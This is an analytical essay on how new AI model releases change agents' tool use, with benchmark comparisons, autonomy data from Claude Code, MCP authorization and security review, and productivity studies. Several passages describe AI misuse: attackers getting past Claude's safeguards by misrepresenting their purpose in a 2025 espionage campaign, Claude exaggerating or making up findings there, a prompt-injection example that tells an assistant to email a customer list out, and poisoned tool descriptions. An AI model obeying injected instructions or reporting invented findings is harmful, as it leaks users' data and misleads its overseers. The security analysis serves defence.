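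On MCPMark, GPT-5 did much better with some tools than with others. It passed 76.19% of tasks with the database PostgreSQL, which can run on the tester's own machine, but only 47.83% with the online workspace Notion and 41.96% with the browser tool Playwright. Von Csefalvay reports that Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, because developers can easily simulate local software and record many examples of its use, whereas online services require logins and limit the number of requests. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, since the tasks may also differ in difficulty. Von Csefalvay points out that an agent with a browser has to interpret web pages as well as fill in formal inputs.

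If the explanation is right, a new model should do best on its first day with popular tools that laboratories can copy. It should do less well with a hospital's private records server, because no laboratory could have trained it on that server.

OpenAI says it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments", but doesn't say how much this contributed to the AutomationBench result. Benchmark scores reflect both general ability and practice with similar tools. For someone whose application already has those tools, the gain is equally useful whichever produced it. This mix makes forecasts harder, though, because a laboratory could produce a jump in tool use without a comparable jump in reasoning, or the reverse.

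### How much the harness adds

A company that replaces only the model in its application may get less than the model can do, because results also depend on the harness. A laboratory may publish scores from a harness that its customers don't use. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar environments that a model has to learn to solve.

According to a footnote, OpenAI ran Astra on its own harness, which changes two settings to better match real-world performance, without specifically targeting the benchmark. OpenAI's table lists the result beside 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 but has no score for Astra without the two changes. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the gap of almost 70 points comes from the model rather than the harness.

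A harness also controls what stays in the model's context window during a long job. When the window filled up, Codex, OpenAI's coding program, used to replace the earlier text with a summary, which could leave out details such as why a particular repair had failed. With Astra, Codex can instead keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows for anything the notes missed. At launch, users had to turn this feature on, and OpenAI planned to make it the default within weeks. Someone who used Astra in Codex on the first day could therefore get better results a month later from the same model and tools.

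The harness can even change which model seems stronger. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) compares results from OpenAI and Anthropic on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In OpenAI's figures, its own GPT-5.5 beats Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by 88.0 to 84.3. In Anthropic's figures, which come from a different harness, Mythos 5 beats GPT-5.5 by 88.0 to about 81.

The rules of a test have similar effects. When Scale AI first opened MCP Atlas to the public, Claude Opus 4.5 led with 62.3%, according to Scale AI's *Open Sourcing MCP Atlas*. In April 2026 the company raised the limit on tool use to 100 calls per task, retried calls that failed due to temporary faults, and adopted a better judge. Opus 4.5 then scored 69.8%. This 7.5-point gain is slightly larger than the gain from Opus 4.5 to 4.6. The best score has risen by about 26 points since the public release,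 but 7.5 of those come from the new rules.

An AI lab's own harness doesn't always improve its model's results. Scale Labs reports that on DrugDiscoveryBench, a set of 82 computing tasks from drug research, Astra scored 68.7% with a simple general-purpose harness and 65.4% with Codex, a difference within the margins of error. The harness probably matters most when a task is long enough that the model would otherwise lose track of earlier results.

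### What can break after a replacement

A new model can have a better average score and still fail at things that its predecessor did well. Bandi and colleagues used an automated system to assign a main cause to each failure on MCP Atlas. Combining those shares with the overall failure rates gives the number of failures per 100 tasks for two successive OpenAI models, with small differences in the totals due to rounding:

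| Main cause of failure | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped too early | 12.2 | 0.9 |
| Misunderstood the task | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Combined the results wrongly | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Called no tools | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| Made a logical error | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Other causes | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| All failures | 29.4 | 24.7 |

GPT-5.5 almost never stopped too early, which accounts for all of its improvement. Several other kinds of failure became more common. Some of this is expected, because a model that keeps going has more chances to make a mistake later in the task. But that can't explain the increase in tasks with no tool calls.

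The change may make errors harder for users to notice. A model that stops too early often leaves an obvious gap in its answer, such as a missing campaign date, but if it reads everything and combines it wrongly, the answer looks complete. A developer who told GPT-5.4 to check that it had answered every part of the question before stopping would probably find it more useful to tell GPT-5.5 to check its conclusions against the tool results.

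Replacing the model can stop an application from working at all. *Why model changes are system changes* describes an agent that read a newsletter inbox every morning and summarised selected publications. It worked with GPT-5.4. After a switch to Gemini Flash 2.5, with the same harness, tools and prompt, the agent replied that it had no access to the inbox and asked for instructions. The case shows that a model can fail to use a working connection. It is one person's experience, and the replacement came from an older generation of models, so it isn't evidence of how often upgrades cause such problems.

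Laboratories also adjust prompts for their own models. When OpenAI ran Astra on FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, it added instructions, similar to those in Codex, to avoid unnecessary test files and unrelated cleanup. A company that calls Astra from its own application with a prompt written for an older model won't have these instructions unless it adds them.

Tool descriptions are harder to adapt, because an MCP server sends the same ones to every model. Schlapbach recommends that descriptions explain how a tool can fail and which other tools it depends on. Weaker models need this information spelled out, though a stronger model may be able to infer some of it. If a developer rewrites a description to correct one model's misunderstanding, the new wording could confuse some of the others.

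The newsletter reader's author recommends keeping a few representative workflows and rerunning them after every model change. For the retailer with the refund tool, these might include a simple refund, a claim it should reject, and a customer who asks for refunds on two orders but is entitled to only one. In the last case, GPT-5.4 might have stopped after the first order, while GPT-5.5 would be more likely to look at both but could still refund the wrong one.

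## Does what agents do in the world jump when a new model is released?

The available data show few clear jumps on release dates. Agents have taken on longer and less supervised work since late 2025, but this shift follows users' growing experience and product changes at least as closely as it follows new models. Most of this evidence comes from one product, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and the pattern may differ for other kinds of work.

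### What a jump would look like

If better models immediately changed what agents do, a graph of agent activity would jump at each release and stay flat in between. If people's habits and trust set the pace, the graph would be a smooth curve, because users keep gaining experience between releases. Jumps could also appear on other dates, such as when a company changes its product's default permissions.

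However, a smooth curve can hide sudden changes for individual users. Suppose an agent works for more than 40 minutes without interruption on 10 out of every 10,000 requests, and a new model doubles that to 20 for anyone who uses it. If everybody switched on launch day, the overall rate would double overnight. If a tenth of the work moved to the new model each week, the overall rate would rise by 1 a week and reach 20 after ten weeks, even though each user's rate doubled when they switched.

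Researchers can avoid this problem by plotting each model separately. But the first people to try a new model are often the keenest users, who might have given it long tasks anyway.

The answer also depends on what is measured. A better model may finish a task in 20 minutes that took its predecessor 40, so working time could fall while the agent gets more done.

### Claude Code from October to January

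Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses two datasets. The first covers whole Claude Code sessions, including how long the agent worked and when users stepped in. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from thousands of customers using Anthropic's model interface. The researchers could study these calls only individually, because the company has no reliable way to link a customer's separate requests. Claude classified the data because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading it themselves.

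A turn in Claude Code starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Only the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

This increase was smooth across model releases, even though Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late November, in the middle of the period. Anthropic argues that autonomy would have jumped at each launch if it depended only on capability. The company suggests that autonomy also rose because experienced users came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious tasks, and because Claude Code itself improved.

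The graph shows a seven-day average, which would spread an overnight jump over a week but wouldn't by itself hide a large one. A large jump could be hidden if people switched to the new model gradually, or if the new model worked faster. The smooth curve is therefore fairly good evidence that people didn't suddenly start leaving the agent alone for longer, but much weaker evidence about how much the agent achieved in that time.

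The curve also fell after mid-January. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and newcomers tend to supervise more closely. People may also have returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study*, a newsletter commentary from the same week, interprets the graph as showing a rebound when Opus 4.6 came out in February. If that is right, the rebound is a small sign of a release effect, but the study ended too soon after the release to show whether it lasted.

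### Approval, involvement and irreversible actions

At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted more, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic thinks people stop checking every step in advance as they gain experience and instead watch for trouble. Some of the difference may arise because people who dislike giving an agent much freedom give up long before their 750th session, which would raise the average even if nobody's trust had grown.

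If trust grows with practice, a new user can take months to give an agent much freedom, but an experienced user may hardly hesitate with a new model. Someone who already approves everything automatically gives the next model the same freedom on its first day. Experienced users could therefore turn a future jump in capability into action faster than the users of 2025 did.

The sample of tool calls covers a wider range of agents, though software engineering accounts for nearly half of it:

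| Tool calls through Anthropic's model interface | Share |
|---|---|
| From agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions | 80% |
| With some apparent human involvement | 73% |
| Apparently irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |

Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Checking each step is less practical when there are hundreds.

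These figures probably make supervision look stronger than it was. When the researchers checked Claude's labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Irreversible actions are a small share of calls, but a million calls would include about 8,000 of them. Some of the irreversible actions in the data were surely simulated. Anthropic cannot tell, for instance, whether a cryptocurrency trade that Claude ordered went through.

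### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares the longest Claude Code turns, about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, with an estimate by METR, which tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

The two numbers measure different things. METR's five hours is the time a skilled person would need, and an agent may finish the same task much sooner. If the agent needed 30 minutes, a 42-minute turn could contain more than five hours of human work. METR's figure is also the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, in a test where nobody interrupts and mistakes have no real consequences. A Claude Code turn ends whenever the agent asks a question, however much work remains. Anthropic acknowledges that the figures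 are not directly comparable, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the size of the overhang.

Data from Anthropic's own employees provide better support. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This suggests that some of the earlier supervision had been unnecessary. But the model, the product and the employees' skill all changed during those months, and Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

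Some of the gap may also be sensible caution. A 50% success rate is far too low for work that nobody checks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that an agent that completes 90% of its tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable working on its own. It also finds that, across generations, models have become noticeably better at judging how confident to be, but only a little more consistent. A user who is waiting for consistency would be right not to give an agent more freedom at every release.

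The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also argue that models can do more than people ask of them. All three companies profit when customers delegate more, so the claim deserves some scrutiny. It is probably true of routine programming, where users can test the result. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work can take nearly as much expertise as doing it, and nobody has measured an overhang in those fields in the same way.

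### A spike after Opus 4.7

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reaches a different conclusion about releases. Jellyfish, which sells software that measures the output of engineering teams, used its customers' Claude Code records to plot the longest turns for each model. With Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile turn length stayed at around 70 to 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, it started lower, rose above 150 minutes during early adoption, and settled near 90 minutes by late April 2026.

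Jellyfish takes this as a sign that new models let agents run longer. Its graph supports a weaker claim, because the later Opus 4.7 figure is within the range of Opus 4.6. Users may have tried the new model on unusually long tasks and then gone back to their normal work, which would be a real but temporary effect of the release.

The spike may also come from very few turns. Jellyfish doesn't publish its total sample size, but it classified 341 feature-building sessions from the longest 0.1%, which implies at least 341,000 sessions or turns overall. If these cover the two months it describes, that is about 5,700 a day, with only five or six in the top 0.1%. The true total is probably several times larger, since agents also did other kinds of work. Even so, when only some customers had switched to Opus 4.7, a few long turns could have moved its line a lot.

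Jellyfish measures each turn from start to finish, including idle time, so some long turns involved little work. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for automated software tests, and another only checked a scheduled job every ten minutes. A slow testing system could therefore lengthen turns as much as a better model could.

Claude Code was also changing. On 24 March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a setting that lets the agent proceed without asking permission for each action, at first only for Team customers. The setting should have lengthened turns with both models, but turns with Opus 4.6 stayed stable, so it can't easily explain the spike unless the same enthusiasts adopted it and the new model together.

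Agents' answers can also get worse without a new model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces a month of complaints to changes in the default reasoning effort, the handling of earlier reasoning and the instructions about brevity. Anthropic had resolved all three by 20 April, within the period of Jellyfish's graph. The changes did not affect the underlying model interface, so customers who called the same models from their own applications did not have this problem.

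Jellyfish's data can support the idea that users experiment when a model arrives. But the data can't show that the model made a lasting difference, because the sample is unknown, the customers are an unusual group and the product was changing. Jellyfish also predicts from METR's trend that agents will run for four hours at a time by the end of 2026, but in doing so it confuses the time a person needs for a task with the time an agent spends on it.

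### Steps without a new model

The clearest increase in agents' freedom during 2026 came from a change to a product's default setting. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans began to use auto mode on 14 August, unless the user or an administrator had set a different mode. A separate classifier now checks each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. The agent goes back to asking for manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

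Many users had already stopped supervising closely. They approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request during a coding session. The testers caught only 13.6% of these requests, while auto mode caught 89%. Testers working on somebody else's code have less to lose than real users, so the human figure may be too low, and Anthropic has an interest in promoting auto mode. The result still suggests that much of the apparent human involvement in its February study may have been users approving requests with little scrutiny.

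In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans. This extends the change beyond programmers to people who have connected their calendars, mailboxes and documents. They will get fewer requests for approval, with no change to their models or tools.

How much users delegate also varies by product, even when the model is the same. In its June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) rated how many decisions users left to the model on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in the chat and office products. Claude Code users choose the most capable models more often, but the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations with Sonnet, a mid-range model. The median chat or office conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the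 median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. People who like to delegate may prefer Claude Code, so the product may not cause the whole gap.

### Counting hours instead of turns

How much agents do also depends on how many people use them and how many agents each person runs at once. A measure of the longest turns doesn't capture either. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

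Growth inside Anthropic has been much faster. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) compared the hours worked by employees with the hours worked by the agents they direct in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Agent hours overtook human hours in March 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, and by August there were six agent hours for every human hour. In the research departments, the ratio was 19 to one. If the overall ratio grew at a steady rate from about one to one in March, it doubled roughly every two months.

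Data from only two dates can't show whether the growth was smooth or came in steps. Anthropic's employees can use models before customers do, so any steps might not match the public release dates. An agent hour also isn't equivalent to a human hour, because one employee can leave several agents running while they wait for tests.

The use of coding agents also spread through the company. Staff outside the technical departments went from two sessions a month in August 2025 to 90 a month in May 2026. One sales representative built a dashboard and a customer tracking system in three to four hours. Better models made this easier, but the representative also had to learn that it was possible and have access to the data.

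### New models rarely arrive alone

Even an exact record of model changes may not show what effect a new model had. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes Zara, an agent that conducts live video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. The researchers reconstructed Zara's history from the company's code and found 27 groups of changes between 26 March and 31 August 2026. Three updates to the public version changed Zara's behaviour, and two of them introduced a new voice model.

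On 12 April, micro1 also rewrote much of the prompt and the software that selects the agent's voice. On 16 July, the next voice model came with shorter prompts and a new way of routing calls by region. If interviews improved the following day, nobody could tell from the dates alone whether the model was the cause. An operator could isolate the model's effect by changing the model first and everything else a week later, but a company that wants the best interviews as soon as possible has little reason to wait.

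This problem affects evidence both for and against a jump. An apparent jump at a release may come from a new prompt, and a new model's benefits may go unnoticed because another change cancelled them out.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Some users don't have to build up trust or get permission. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made only a few key decisions in each operation.

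The attackers relied mostly on existing security tools and built a system around Claude that used MCP to call those tools and read the results. MCP made the connection easier but didn't authorize access to anyone's systems. The attackers could have connected the tools without it, so the case doesn't show that the campaign depended on MCP.

The model had also changed. Anthropic attributed the campaign to advances over the previous year in models' general ability, autonomy and access to tools. It described a gradual build-up and did not attribute the campaign to one launch.

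The attackers' willingness probably changed least. A state-backed group doesn't need consent from its victims or approval from a compliance department, and it can accept many failed attempts. The group still had to get around Claude's safeguards, which it did by misrepresenting the purpose of the work. People also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or made them up. An attacker therefore skips most of the permission stage but still has to do some testing, and could put a jump in capability to use sooner than a cautious company could.

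### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Its first version appeared in November 2025 under another name, and it spread rapidly in late January 2026. Many of its users preferred Anthropic's models, but the surge didn't coincide with a major Anthropic release. It came about two months after Opus 4.5 and shortly before Opus 4.6.

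Recent models had made such an agent more useful, but people could already use those models in other applications. OpenClaw added a convenient host with broad access to files, programs and accounts, and it didn't need a ready-made connector for everything. Latent Space describes a hobbyist who plugged a $30 radio into a Mac mini and told the agent to connect to it. OpenClaw configured the radio, installed the software and wrote a program to listen for messages. The user could then control smart-home devices and send voice messages without internet access, which was useful during power cuts in Ukraine.

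In that setup, two small models on the user's own computer sorted the incoming messages and wrote the replies. Everyday operation therefore didn't require the strongest model, although building the connection may have required a better model than these two. A commenter warned that OpenClaw often needs extensive permissions and could expose the whole system if someone exploited it. Its users either didn't know about this risk or accepted it for convenience.

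OpenClaw users could also change models and keep the same agent. In February, Anthropic stopped them from using its Claude subscriptions to run OpenClaw, and OpenAI employees pointed out the same day that they could still use OpenAI's plans.

Of the possible causes, users' willingness to give an agent access seems to have changed most here. Thousands of people granted access that most companies would take months to approve. They may have been unusually adventurous, and early enthusiasm doesn't show how many kept using the agent. But their computers were then set up for any later model to use, with permissions that no employer had to review.

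### Incidents during laboratory tests

In the 2026 incidents Bloomberg described, laboratories' test models entered other companies' platforms. Bloomberg does not link that access to tools connected through MCP, and general internet access could have been enough. The incidents took place before the models were released, so a graph of customers' activity around launch dates would miss them.

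## What still delays the effect when the connection is immediate?

A company that has already connected its systems can connect a new model to them within a day, but months may pass before the model changes how much the company gets done. In between, people have to decide what the model may do, check its work and rearrange their own jobs around it. These steps limit how much time a tool protocol can save.

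### Removing one stage of five

Suppose the retailer with the refund tool needs 300 days from a model's launch until the model settles disputed refunds as a normal part of the business. The numbers are only an illustration:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Release | 10 |
| Connection | 60 |
| Permission | 50 |
| Testing | 50 |
| Reorganisation | 130 |
| Total | 300 |

If the stages run one after another and a ready-made connection removes the second, the total falls to 240 days, a saving of 20%. Removing a stage can't save more than that stage's share of the total. Even if the release and the connection were both instant, this retailer would still have 230 days of work.

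An instant connection saves less time when stages overlap. If the security team reviews the request while developers build the connection, the two stages together take 60 days instead of 110, and the whole process takes 250 days. Making the connection instant then saves only 10 days, or 4%, because the review still takes 50.

### Granting access to an account

MCP's maintainers say that authorization takes up most of developers' integration time. It involves both connecting systems and granting permission. Some of this work is technical. For example, the retailer's assistant must identify itself to the accounting system's authorization server before it can use the system. Many applications do this by registering automatically on first contact. The July 2026 revision of MCP instead favours having the application publish a description of itself at a web address for the authorization server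 to read.

Small errors in authorization can stop a connection from working. Model Context Protocol describes authorization servers that rejected desktop programs because the login sent users back to an address on their own computer. Under the new rules, an application states what type of program it is when it registers automatically, which should prevent this. An application that uses several authorization servers must also check which one issued a login code before redeeming it. Otherwise an attacker who runs one of the servers might obtain a code issued by another.

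Software kits can do much of this work, but somebody at the retailer still has to decide how much access to grant. The accounting system may offer only a broad permission to change invoices, while the manager wants to allow only refunds of up to $50, so a developer has to build the narrower limit. A gateway, a program that filters traffic between hosts and servers, can block `issue_refund` by its name in the message header, but it has to read the amount inside the message to enforce the $50 limit.

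MCP has an optional extension called enterprise-managed authorization. It lets a company's identity provider, the system employees use to log in to their other software, vouch for each employee to a service's authorization server. That server can then issue a token without showing the employee a consent page. In a company with 1,000 employees and ten services, an administrator can make ten decisions in place of up to 10,000 consents by employees.

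This saves a lot of clicking, but the administrator now decides for 1,000 people at once and may want more time for each decision. The extension also works only with hosts, identity providers and services that support it. It probably helps most with routine services, such as a shared calendar, where access is unlikely to need much debate.

### Why tools need a joint security review

A security team cannot judge each tool in isolation, because text from one tool can misdirect an agent's use of the others. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from a Tencent security laboratory, explains that a model treats tool descriptions as trusted context, so a malicious description can steer its behaviour. Instructions hidden in a web page or email that the agent processes can do the same.

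For example, a stranger might send the retailer a message that instructs the assistant to email the customer list to an outside address. The tools for reading messages, looking up customers and sending email are each fairly harmless alone, but an assistant with all three could follow that instruction and leak the list. The reviewer could have the host require human approval for outgoing email, or remove the customer list from any task that involves messages from strangers.

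The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of tools. Ten servers make 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. A reviewer can simplify this by sorting tools by whether they bring in outside text, expose private data or send something out. Even so, a connection that takes a minute to add can require the reviewer to recheck everything already connected.

Earlier approvals may also stop being valid. A server's operator can change a tool's description after the security team has approved it, which Yang and colleagues list among the new kinds of attack. A replacement model inherits the old model's access but may be worse at ignoring hidden instructions.

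AI can do some of the reviewing. Yang and colleagues have released an open-source system that uses a language model to audit MCP servers, because fixed rules miss flaws that depend on the meaning of text. The system treats everything it examines as untrusted, since a hidden instruction could mislead the auditing model too. Such tools may shorten the first screening considerably, but the company still has to decide which remaining risks to accept.

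### How much testing is enough

A firm tests a new model before trusting it with refunds because a better average score can hide new kinds of mistake, as the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 did on MCP Atlas. The amount of testing depends on how rare the mistakes have to be. If a model wrongly handled 1% of disputes, the chance that it would get through n independent cases without a mistake would be

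0.99ⁿ

which falls to about 5% when n is 300. The retailer therefore needs some 300 cases without a mistake before it can be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000.

If the retailer kept its old disputes and knows the right decision in each, it can test the model on 3,000 of them in a day or so. Unusual cases are a bigger obstacle. If one dispute in 200 involves organised fraud, 3,000 disputes contain only about 15 such cases, far too few to measure a low error rate.

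Old records also can't show how customers will react to the new model's messages, or what it will do with abilities that its predecessor lacked. To find out, the retailer might let the model recommend decisions for a few weeks while employees still make them. Some mistakes take much longer to appear. A bank may not learn for a year or more that its agent recommended loans to people who could not repay them.

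### What the rules for banks and medical software require

Current US bank guidance sets no specific duty to revalidate a generative AI system when the underlying model changes. *What Model Risk Guidance Update Means For Banks* (Coleman, Stapleton and Naimon, 2026) reports that on 17 April 2026 three federal regulators replaced the framework that had governed banks' use of models since 2011. The new guidance, SR 26-2, keeps validation and continuing checks as core requirements of good practice. According to Mondaq's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2*, it directs the most scrutiny to models that support critical decisions.

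But SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI. It still covers conventional machine learning, as the consultancy KDOA (2026) points out. The guidance therefore applies to a bank's statistical credit-scoring model but not to a language-model agent that reads the score and drafts a letter to the applicant.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly addressed this gap on 4 November. It gave its examiners a framework for what it calls "super intelligence", a term that here includes ordinary generative AI and agents. The framework (OCC, 2026) covers model risk, outside vendors, testing and performance monitoring, among other subjects. It imposes no new requirements on banks, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, but it indicates what examiners may ask about.

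KDOA notes that examiners can still act against unsafe or unsound practices, and Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must manage the risks even without definitive guidance. Each bank has to write its own policy on model changes, so one may repeat all its tests for every new model while another treats the change as a routine software update. Testing can therefore take much longer at one bank than at another that uses the same model.

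In the US, a manufacturer of medical software needs a new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it changes a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It can avoid a separate application for each change by getting the FDA to approve in advance a plan that describes the intended changes and the tests each must pass. Switching to a much more capable language model may be hard to fit into such a plan, because the manufacturer has to specify the changes beforehand. These rules apply to software that counts as a medical device, so they normally wouldn't cover a hospital's scheduling assistant.

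### One company's attempt to double its output

Programmers had agents earlier than most workers, so the best evidence on reorganisation comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its technology chief set a public target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues can review before it is merged into the project. The company paid for the tools without limiting licences or usage, so access was not much of an obstacle.

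The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. For the main comparison, He and colleagues kept the 564 developers with at least three active months. Their average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

Some of the increase may have had other causes. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. They estimated a gain of 1.46 times by April 2026. Only about 12% came when a developer first used AI, and the rest accumulated with use. Two stricter methods, which compare users only with developers who had not yet started, give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. These methods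 may understate an effect that grows over time, but their results leave the size of the gain uncertain.

Developers produced more code than their colleagues could carefully review. The company's total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The company responded mainly by automating reviews:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
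|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | About 19% | About 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That measure would not detect slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The number of pull requests also measures activity better than value. However, pull requests became larger during the study, so developers did not reach the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

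Old systems held back the gains. Output rose by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. Newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason. A company whose main product runs on code from 2012 may have to reorganise the code as well as the staff before a better model helps much.

Cost can also delay the effect. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. A company with a fixed budget might have stopped long before reaching the target.

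### From written code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and found the same kind of obstacle on a larger scale. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, which reduced the risk that the comparison group was secretly using AI. They then measured changes at several points between writing a line of code and releasing a new version of a program:

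| Measure, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption | Automatic code completion | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Adding agents that work independently brings the combined increase in commits to 180%, but the combined increase in releases is only 30%. The 30% figure leaves out the independent agents, which cannot publish releases themselves, and covers only the minority of developers who had published releases before. Comparing the two figures therefore slightly exaggerates the gap, but the increase is also smaller for releases than for code within each column of the table.

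Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each step combines the output of the previous step with human work, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for scarce human attention. If AI multiplies the code reaching a step by A and the human work stays fixed, the step's output grows by a factor of

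[θA⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

where θ measures how much the step depends on incoming code. With θ at 0.5, chosen here for illustration, doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. The second great leap in coding ability would therefore add little unless the company also changed how it reviews and releases software, or unless AI took over those steps too.

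More software does not necessarily lead to more use, either. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose from mid-2025, but total use of those apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which, and their data do not include software that companies build for internal use.

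The two programming studies differ on how quickly a new model matters. Demirer and colleagues found that the gain in commits among the earliest adopters of Claude Code rose sharply once Claude Opus 4.5 came out. They credit the new model more than practice, because these people had all started at about the same time and their gain had been stable under the previous model. In the other study, He and colleagues could not isolate any such effect. When they tested an invented release date in August 2025, a month without a launch, its apparent effect was as large as those of the real release dates.

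The GitHub result is the better evidence of a response to a release, though its data after Opus 4.5 cover only the last weeks of 2025. It also measures commits, which come early in the process. A new model could increase the amount of code within weeks but still take many months to affect finished products.

### From individual work to company earnings

The best recent numbers from outside software come from a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June. Among organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, the share scaling AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Among smaller organisations it stayed at 22%. Although 80% of all respondents said that AI had improved their own productivity, the share who attributed any effect on operating earnings to AI stayed at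 37%.

The financial effect may have grown even though the share of organisations reporting one stayed at 37%. That share counts organisations with any effect, so a firm that gained $1 million last year and $50 million this year is counted the same way both times. The answers are also estimates by employees, who may not know how much AI added to earnings. Still, the flat share suggests that the spread of agents in large firms has not yet produced a financial result that people notice in many more firms.

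Reorganisation may explain part of the difference. Nearly three-quarters of the most successful respondents said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. But the most successful group had only 92 members, and firms that already earn more from AI may have more reason to redesign their work. McKinsey also sells advice on such redesigns.

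Managers seem to expect faster changes than they achieve. In the 2025 survey, 32% expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Some may have overestimated the models, while others may have found that they could not cut a job until they had reassigned the parts AI did not do.

### Do institutions set the pace?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known general argument for slow effects in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. They argue that adoption can go no faster than people, organisations and laws can adapt. Safety requirements slow it further where mistakes are dangerous.

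AI has been compared with electricity. Factory owners gained little at first when they replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors and trained workers to use them. On this view, MCP makes it faster to connect AI to tools, but organizations still have to change how they work before they see large gains.

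The programming studies and the McKinsey survey fit this argument fairly well, but they cover at most a few years, so they cannot confirm its timescale. Ten months to double one measure of output is also much faster than the decades that electrification took.

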